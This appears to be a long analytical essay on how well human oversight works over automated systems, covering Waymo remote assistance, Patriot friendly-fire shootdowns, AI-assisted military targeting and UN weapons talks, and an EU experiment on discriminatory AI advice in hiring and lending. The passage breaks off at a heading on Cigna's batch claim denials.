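Delay is a good reason to keep advice strictly separate from driving. A remote driver sees the road late, and the car receives the driver's commands late. With 150 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 35 mph travels 4.7 metres during the round trip. With 250 milliseconds each way it travels 7.8 metres, and it travels further while the driver reacts. At 10 mph, the car travels only 2.2 metres during the longer round trip, which makes Tesla's speed limit sensible. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says no research has identified such a threshold for advice.

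A school bus loading children will usually still be there half a second later. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", so the agent's reading and thinking take far longer than sending the messages over the network. The delay is acceptable as long as the car handles everything urgent itself and keeps checking that the answer still fits the scene. Waymo says it does not rely on agents to avoid collisions.

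This division of labour worked in a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which the remote agent could not have prevented the impact but had time to deal with what followed. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries, and then stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

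Waymo also reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure and covers the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the agents contribute. But it makes it hard to argue that a car without a driver or a constant remote watcher must be more dangerous than an ordinary one.

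### When stopped cars are in the way

A car needs a safe state in which to wait for advice. Standing still is usually safe enough on a quiet street but may not be on a motorway, so Aurora's trucks have to be able to pull off the road if nobody answers. Waymo has a tool for moving a car onto the shoulder for the same reason.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped mid-ride and disrupted traffic. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the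 slow replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

The load condition explains how this can happen even with enough agents for an ordinary day. In a hypothetical case, 70 agents who each take 20 seconds per request can answer 210 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars request help within the same minute, the last one waits almost five minutes. A single power cut can make hundreds of cars request help at once, so a company that plans for the average number of requests will have too few agents for such a surge. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that it showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

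Stopping may have been reasonable for each car on its own, but together the stopped cars became an obstacle. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars in a particular order. An agent who takes one request at a time from a general pool can't easily do that, because it requires seeing the whole street and directing several cars.

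Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, transfer requests to another centre or take some taxis out of service. The last option works even when no more staff are available, provided Zoox does it before the cars have stopped in the road.

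## Military targeting: approving strikes in seconds

A Waymo car can usually stand still until a person responds, but an air-defence crew has to decide before an incoming missile arrives. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft, hit two allied planes and killed three airmen. Armed forces have since begun to use software at an earlier stage, to suggest whom or what to attack. Officers then approve the suggestions, and in one war they reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each.

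### A veto over an automatic missile

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the battery's crew thought they were under attack. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, they had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to an aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

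John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the Army's study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which puts the crew on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

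To use a veto, a crew needs a reason to think the machine is wrong, and the console offered few. According to MIT Technology Review, it displayed the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon does not show how narrowly the software reached its conclusion. The crew needed outside information to dispute it, but most sources of that information were unreliable or unavailable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the coded signals meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not reliably share what their radars detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) called for controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft.

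Training made a veto even less likely. The Defense Science Board found that the Army had taught operators to trust the software, which must have added to their automation bias. According to the briefing, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills officers needed to track aircraft. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

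The system's record against missiles seemed to justify the trust. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which sounds like a very low error rate. It looks different from the console, where a crew has to make a decision only when the system proposes to fire. Of the 11 engagements, two were against friendly aircraft:

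2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

A crew that always trusted the system would therefore have been wrong almost one time in five. The same software would have made far fewer mistakes per engagement in a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, the kind its automatic mode was meant for.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Doing so, however, allowed the launcher to fire at any target, not just one that someone had checked. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic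 mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they were attacking an aircraft. He mainly blames the automatic mode, which gave operators few ways to influence what it engaged, short of stopping the engagement. They had about a minute to act, and their screen showed the aircraft as a missile.

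The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Nobody shot down another friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

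### Lavender: about 20 seconds per name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of the war in Gaza in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 of them. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name and approving dozens a day. The check was mainly to make sure that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

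According to the officers, the army adopted the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman marked in error, but not a man who shared a name with a militant or had inherited his phone.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The account comes from unnamed officers, and the military disputes its most important point, which is how carefully a person checked each name.

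If the officers' account is accurate, much of their hurry came from the army's wish for more targets, which it could have changed, whereas Patriot crews cannot control how fast a missile arrives. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 60 names would finish in 20 minutes, but could have spent ten minutes on each in a ten-hour day. Some decisions may still have been urgent, because a target found at home might leave before the check was complete.

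### Maven and the war with Iran

More is known about the Maven Smart System, software built by the US company Palantir, because Pentagon officials have praised it publicly. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. He also credited Maven with reducing the time needed to coordinate targeting in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

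In a May report for CNN, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Sean Lyngaas described software that combines data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources, identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for commanders to consider. Sources familiar with the operations said AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, said the system he helped build could handle more than a thousand targets a day and that his successor was using it.

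A commentary in War on the Rocks divides the day by that number and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure is easy to misread. It is the average interval between strikes, and several people can review different targets at the same time. If a proper review takes half an hour, a thousand a day require

1,000 / 24 × 0.5 ≈ 21 reviewers

on duty around the clock, which a large military could certainly provide. The 86 seconds would describe the actual time per decision only if a single commander had to approve every strike without a break. Nor did anyone report it as a measured review time, as the officers in the Lavender account did with their 20 seconds. The Pentagon has not published how long its reviewers take or how often they reject a target.

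Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. This may well be true of who makes the decisions, but it doesn't address how well they make them. Members of Congress disagreed on whether to be reassured. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, who was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

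The hearing followed a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, in the first hours of the war. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Whether AI contributed to the mistake is a separate question. Three senior Democratic senators asked inspectors general to investigate, and their letter mentioned public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

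| Claim about Minab | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A US strike hit the school by mistake | Pentagon investigators, according to the New York Times | Preliminary finding |
| At least 168 children died | Iranian state media | Other reports give at least 175 dead, mostly children |
| An AI platform used outdated data | Public reports that the senators cite | Alleged |
| Maven identified the school as a target | Nobody; lawmakers asked whether it had | Unknown |
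| A person checked the target's accuracy | Nobody; lawmakers asked this too | Unknown |

In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role. Another US senator, quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, said there was "no reason to believe" AI was involved in any targeting in the war. This claim is hard to reconcile with Stanley's testimony, though it could still be true of this strike.

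If old data did cause the mistake, a human check would have helped only if the reviewer had newer data. A reviewer who checks a suggested target against the same outdated map will find that it matches, whether they take 20 seconds or an hour. Analysts working entirely by hand could have made the same error. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

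### Tracking and tracing

"A human made the decision" can describe a decision made after careful investigation or with a single click. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a stricter standard, and in 2013 the British organisation Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread quickly when governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations the following year. Merely pressing a button did not count as meaningful control, but the phrase did not specify what a person must do instead.

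Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if their behaviour comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from a person to a system of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

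- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. If there is a good reason not to fire, the system should not fire.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

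A system can meet both conditions without anyone approving each action. For example, an automatic defence that fires only at objects on a ballistic path, in airspace closed to aircraft, could meet them if the commander who switched it on understood it and accepted responsibility. A system can also fail both conditions even if someone approves every action.

The Patriot system used in 2003 failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overriding reason not to shoot down their own side's aircraft, but the software responded to features of a radar track and sometimes misclassified an aircraft or interference as a missile. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. There, a wrong shot would have mattered little compared with a missed warhead.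 The Army used similar logic in the crowded skies over Iraq, where the risk of hitting friendly aircraft should have weighed much more heavily.

Tracing is more complicated, because the tactical director held a responsible position but did not understand, when he gave his order, that it would launch a missile. Hawley had warned in a 1992 working paper that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode, and a specialist on the later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The decision to rely on the system can therefore be traced to senior officers who could have known the risk. Yet the board recommended a reprimand for the director, who fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the driver in Tempe does.

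A 20-second approval formally puts a person in the loop. But if the Lavender account is accurate, it failed the tracking condition, because the officer's check responded to hardly any of the relevant facts, such as whether the man was a fighter, who else was in the building, and whether the information was current. There can also be reasons not to strike a lawful target. The commentary in War on the Rocks gives the hypothetical example of a commander whom the law would permit an army to kill, but who is quietly exploring a ceasefire. A reviewer who checks only that his name is on the list would not learn about the ceasefire effort.

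Tracing is different, because responsibility could be traced to the commanders who authorised the use of a list with a known error rate of about 10 per cent and would have understood its effects fairly well. The approving officers would then add little except another person to blame. If analysts independently examined each target, as the Israeli military says, the arrangement might meet both conditions. Settling this would require records of what the analysts looked at and how often they rejected a target, rather than a statement that they were present.

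### Is the demand too vague, or too slow?

Critics have a point when they object that nobody can measure "meaningful". For about 20 years, the Pentagon had required "positive human control" over systems such as the Patriot without clearly defining it, and Hawley found that people considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the console. Defenders can reply that the law of war also relies on terms that call for judgement, such as proportionality, and that armies manage to apply them. The two conditions also give investigators specific questions to ask, but they set no threshold. Investigators can use them to identify a 20-second check of a target's sex as inadequate, but an army can't use them to determine whether five minutes would be enough.

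Another objection is that no single person ever controlled a weapon in the way the phrase suggests. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control is distributed over planning, intelligence, legal review and command. A pilot who drops a bomb on coordinates chosen days earlier may know little about the target, so looking only at the pilot would miss most of the human judgement. This is a good argument against requiring a person to deliberate at the moment of firing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept it, since tracing allows the responsible person to be anywhere in the chain.

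Distributed control can justify quick approvals only if someone has actually considered each important question at some stage. The planner may rely on the approving officer to catch mistakes, while the officer assumes the planner made none. This becomes more likely if software takes over the stage where people used to do most of the thinking. The War on the Rocks commentary calls a related danger the "triage trap", in which software has already determined which options a commander sees.

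The argument for automating decisions because of speed is strongest in missile defence. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who had to approve each shot could not keep up. The Defense Science Board also thought a largely automatic design was necessary for heavy missile attacks, but called for more operator control in conditions like those of 2003. Human control then has to come earlier, when commanders decide where, when and against what to permit automatic fire. They also need to revisit that decision, because a setting that suits a missile salvo becomes dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying.

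People make a similar argument for target lists, saying that the side that decides faster has the advantage. But an army choosing whom to attack next week can usually hire more reviewers, judging by the arithmetic for Maven. It can also use software to check suggested targets. The commentary proposes a "live red team", an AI that continuously tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. This could direct human attention to the doubtful cases, but like any second check, it would probably miss an error if it relied on the same data as the first.

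### What governments have agreed

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has never adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard. The directive's wording is useful because the appropriate level differs between a salvo of missiles and a single vehicle on a road. But as Lyngaas points out, it leaves open what counts as appropriate. It also requires only judgement, which a commander can exercise in advance without being able to change anything later. A Pentagon official told CNN that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. That description doesn't fit a Patriot in automatic mode, which fires without an operator's approval.

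International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's types of targets, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out on its own. They should also ensure people can deactivate it in time, give operators understandable displays and guard against automation bias. Most of these measures are work over the loop, and they address what went wrong with the Patriot better than another approval button would.

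The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, called the result monumental. Austria said in the same meeting that the result was well below expectations because a few delegations had forced late deletions, and Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control. Turkey had already said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the words "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

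The definition of these weapons matters as much as the wording on control. The December draft covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, and in September the chair stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do. A Patriot would seem to qualify, because it has an automatic mode. Software that only suggests targets for a person to approve would not, so even a 20-second approval could be enough to keep a targeting system outside the agreement.

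Before the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations, but they did not succeed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that more than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, and that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both argue that existing law is sufficient, while others see gaps in accountability because that law places duties on states and people, not machines (ThePrint, March).

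The countries agreed instead that the experts should develop an instrument over the next two years. The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* called it a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

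## The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment: reviewing cases one at a time

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that professionals who reviewed an AI's advice did not stop it from discriminating. Human review should work better in hiring and lending than in a targeting cell, because recruiters and loan officers rarely have to decide in 20 seconds and can read an application twice or ask a colleague. The EU's AI Act relies on such review when it requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

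### Choosing between two applicants

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for a job and a loan. For the job, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, and they averaged 61. For the loan, they received 100 points, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how many to pay back. On average, they paid back 108.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details which applicants would do well. The models they called fair used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a short questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

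That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a discriminatory one. Each professional picked one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. They were in the loop, since the AI could only recommend. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower repaid more.

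These overseers had unusually good conditions for noticing discrimination. The researchers told them whether the AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female". The overseers were under no time pressure, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished the survey in less than five minutes.

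### What the overseers did with the advice

Overseers followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one equally often, although Gaudeul and her colleagues had predicted that they would follow the fair one more. Neither AI had much influence on their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, overseers chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

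The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy design team, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), emphasises instead that they were just as likely to follow either kind of AI advice. Both statements are correct, but the second can suggest that overseers usually followed the advice, which the figures don't support. In a conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

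| Who chose | Sums solved by the person hired | Points repaid by the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Overseers with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Fair AI, if always followed | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Overseers with the discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Discriminatory AI, if always followed | 64.8 | 119.8 |

The overseers chose applicants no better than chance, and the advice did not help them. A recruiter who always followed the discriminatory AI would have earned about €6.85 on average instead of €6.00, so the payments rewarded discrimination. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside to test the models on.

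The advice was weak, but it still affected who was chosen. Without AI, overseers slightly preferred women, picking the woman about 54 per cent of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. Overseers chose Italians less often when the discriminatory AI advised them, and the change was larger among Italian overseers, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone.

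The effect of the discriminatory AI on women is less clear than its effect on Italians. The report's summary and the conference paper both state that the AI turned the preference for women into a bias against them. The report's detailed analysis finds only that the preference shrank overall, though it reversed among male overseers.

Fair AI advice did not remove the overseers' own biases. German overseers remained biased against Italians when they used it. In both countries, people who had stated a preference for a certain gender or nationality beforehand chose accordingly, with or without AI.

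The researchers had worried that a fair AI might help people discriminate. Suppose a recruiter will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. The true scores are 7 for her and 6 for him. If an accurate AI reports those scores, the recruiter hires the man. Without the AI, the recruiter might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire her by luck. The experiment gave no sign of this effect, since the overseers' preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. But these overseers made little use of the advice, and people who relied on it more might behave differently.

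The researchers could not have learned any of this by asking the overseers. Overseers who used the discriminatory AI rated it as fair as the others rated the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. How much people said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it.

### "Whose perspective are we taking?"

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, then held group workshops with seven of them, all Italian. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One banker asked whether they were taking the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

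In the survey, 71 per cent of the professionals said their company had a diversity policy, but most of those interviewed did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI. The interviewees were few and all had volunteered, so their answers can't show how common such attitudes are, but they suggest why a warning about bias had so little effect. An overseer who thinks the employer wants the most profitable applicant may read "men get a higher grade" as useful information.

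The interviewees thought they could judge soft qualities and unusual combinations of circumstances better than an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that the AI may be better at judging combinations. Their screen listed one grade per characteristic, which made the model look as if it only added up the grades, although it could take account of how the characteristics interact. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

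In a separate workshop, experts on fairness questioned whether removing gender and nationality from the "fair" AI had made it fair. If women earn less on average, a model that gives higher scores to people with higher incomes can put women at a disadvantage even when gender is not one of its inputs. An overseer looking at the grades would see only a minus sign beside "Income", with no indication of the link to gender.

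### How many files it takes to see a gap

Only a comparison of rates reveals this kind of fault, as with the lender that refused applicants from one district twice as often as others. Suppose a system rejects 30 per cent of applicants from group A and 20 per cent from group B, although the two groups are equally qualified. Out of every 100 applicants from group A, it rejects 10 more than it would at group B's rate. But any one of the 30 rejected applicants might have been rejected at that lower rate too.

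A reviewer who counts rejections still has to allow for chance. If the reviewer sees n files from each group, the standard error of the gap, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / n)

By a common convention, a gap stands out if it is about twice its standard error, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in 20. The observed gap also varies, so a reviewer who wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real gap needs it to be 2.8 standard errors wide. That gives

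n = 2.8² × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.10² ≈ 290

files from each group, or 580 in all.

| Files from each group | Expected rejections, A and B | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the gap stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 and 6 | 11 points | 14% |
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 6 points | 38% |
| 290 | 87 and 58 | 4 points | 80% |
| 500 | 150 and 100 | 3 points | 96% |

A reviewer who reads 30 files a day would need about four weeks and have to keep a tally by group throughout. If only one applicant in ten belongs to group A, the total rises to almost 1,800 files. Splitting the work among five reviewers makes the task harder unless someone combines their tallies.

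Many organisations also send reviewers only the refusals. Someone who reads 87 refusals from group A and 58 from group B can't tell whether the system treats the groups differently or whether more people from group A applied. The reviewer also needs the approvals to calculate each group's rejection rate.

The same arithmetic applies to detecting a reviewer's own bias. Someone would need about 1,100 choices between a man and a woman to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the overseers' 54 per cent preference for women from an even split. Each overseer made 12 choices, some of them between two people of the same gender. The researchers could detect the preference because the group without AI made 5,520 choices in total.

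### A hotline where workers noticed wrong scores

Case reviewers can also catch a different kind of error. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score, and county guidelines strongly encouraged them to investigate the highest-scoring cases. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones.

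Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had told them and could look up the family's records on child welfare and criminal history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) attributes their better decisions to this access and to their freedom to depart from the score. A worker who reads about several earlier investigations and then sees a low score has a reason to distrust the score, even without knowing what went wrong in the software.

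The professionals in the European experiment had no such reason. The researchers had deliberately given them only the six characteristics that the discriminatory AI used. They could object on principle to the AI's use of gender, but they had no facts about an applicant that could show the grade was wrong. They were like a reviewer who checks a suggested target against the same outdated map used to choose it.

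| | Allegheny hotline | European experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the AI's | The call itself | None |
| Type of error | Wrong score for a particular family | Unequal treatment of groups |
| Where it shows | In one case, by comparison with the records | In the AI's grades, or in results across many cases |
| Setting | Real decisions, in the workers' usual job | Short task with small payments |

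The Allegheny result has limits. Workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they still followed some. The study also relied on an accident, so the researchers could not assign wrong scores at random. A hotline worker who catches a miscalculated score may still miss that the tool tends to overrate the risk in poor families, because each score would seem consistent with the records.

HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. This is plausible where a loan officer can find out something new, for example that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave.

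### When people and AI do better together

Gaudeul and colleagues found that AI advice did not improve people's decisions, and that people would have done better by simply following it. They describe this result as typical. But when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, they found that people with AI usually did better than people alone, though on average worse than the better of the two working alone. These losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to fall short of the AI when it was better.

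To override an AI selectively, people need some way of telling its good outputs from its bad ones. Both studies fit this. The professionals in Europe could not predict who would add up numbers quickly, so their overrides mostly replaced a better guess with a worse one. The hotline workers knew things that the tool did not.

People do choose which advice to follow, but often by whether they already agree with it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which police officers followed an AI's advice when it matched their own professional intuition. They also cite a 2021 study in which only evaluators aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. Reviewers who behave like the police officers will tend to let through the errors they would have made themselves, which are the errors where a second opinion would be most useful.

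Research on accuracy also can't show whether people and AI make fair decisions together, because they can become more accurate while treating one group worse, as the discriminatory models did when they used gender and nationality. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment in Denmark, note that few experiments compare the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together. The European experiment is valuable because it made this comparison with professionals, although adding numbers for five minutes is a poor model of a job, and the participants objected to some of the characteristics they had to judge by.

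### Checking decisions in bulk

Software can compare results across many cases in seconds if someone has recorded the decisions and the applicants' groups. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a study of German companies, observes that discriminatory patterns are often easier to detect and correct in algorithms than in human practice. A tester can give a model two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and see at once whether the score changes, whereas a recruiter who saw both would probably recognise the test.

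Testing the model alone is not enough if people can override it. In the hypothetical company below, a fair AI recommends equal numbers of Germans and Italians, and reviewers reject some of them.

| | Germans | Italians |
|---|---|---|
| Equally qualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended by the AI | 300 | 300 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 30 | 60 |
| Hired | 270 | 240 |

The company would find the problem soonest by examining the overrides. Reviewers overrode the AI for 20 per cent of recommended Italians and 10 per cent of recommended Germans, a gap of about three and a half standard errors. An audit of the AI would show nothing wrong, and an audit of who was hired would show a gap of three percentage points, which is only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance.

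Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides, ask people to justify them, and test decisions for fairness after people have intervened. They also suggest limiting overrides to factors that only a person can judge. This would make better use of what people know, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. The professionals saw judging soft qualities as their particular strength, but the researchers warn that bias can easily enter the interviews where those qualities are judged.

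Auditors work over the loop. They need enough time, data on applicants' gender or nationality, and the authority to change a threshold or retrain a model. They also need a measure of who is equally qualified, which is often the hardest part because rejected applicants never get to show how they would have performed, and past performance ratings may themselves be biased.

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), people have no stable understanding of what an unbiased outcome would be in areas such as hiring, so it is hard to determine whether an AI unduly influenced a reviewer. The paper considers expert testimony the only viable way to prove automation bias for now. Comparing outcomes partly avoids this difficulty, because a company can find and correct an unexplained gap without establishing what any reviewer was thinking.

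The company still has to decide what to do about the people it has already rejected. In the example where the system refuses 30 per cent of applications from group A and 20 per cent from group B, the audit shows that about 10 refusals in every 100 applications from group A would not have happened at group B's rate, but it can't show which ones. The company would have to reopen all 30, preferably with information the system did not have the first time.

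## Insurance denials signed in batches, and the legal tests of human involvement

Having a doctor properly review a health insurance claim can cost the insurer more than paying the bill. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had avoided this cost by using software to pick out claims to deny and having its doctors sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and each of these denials had a doctor's signature.

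### How PxDx worked

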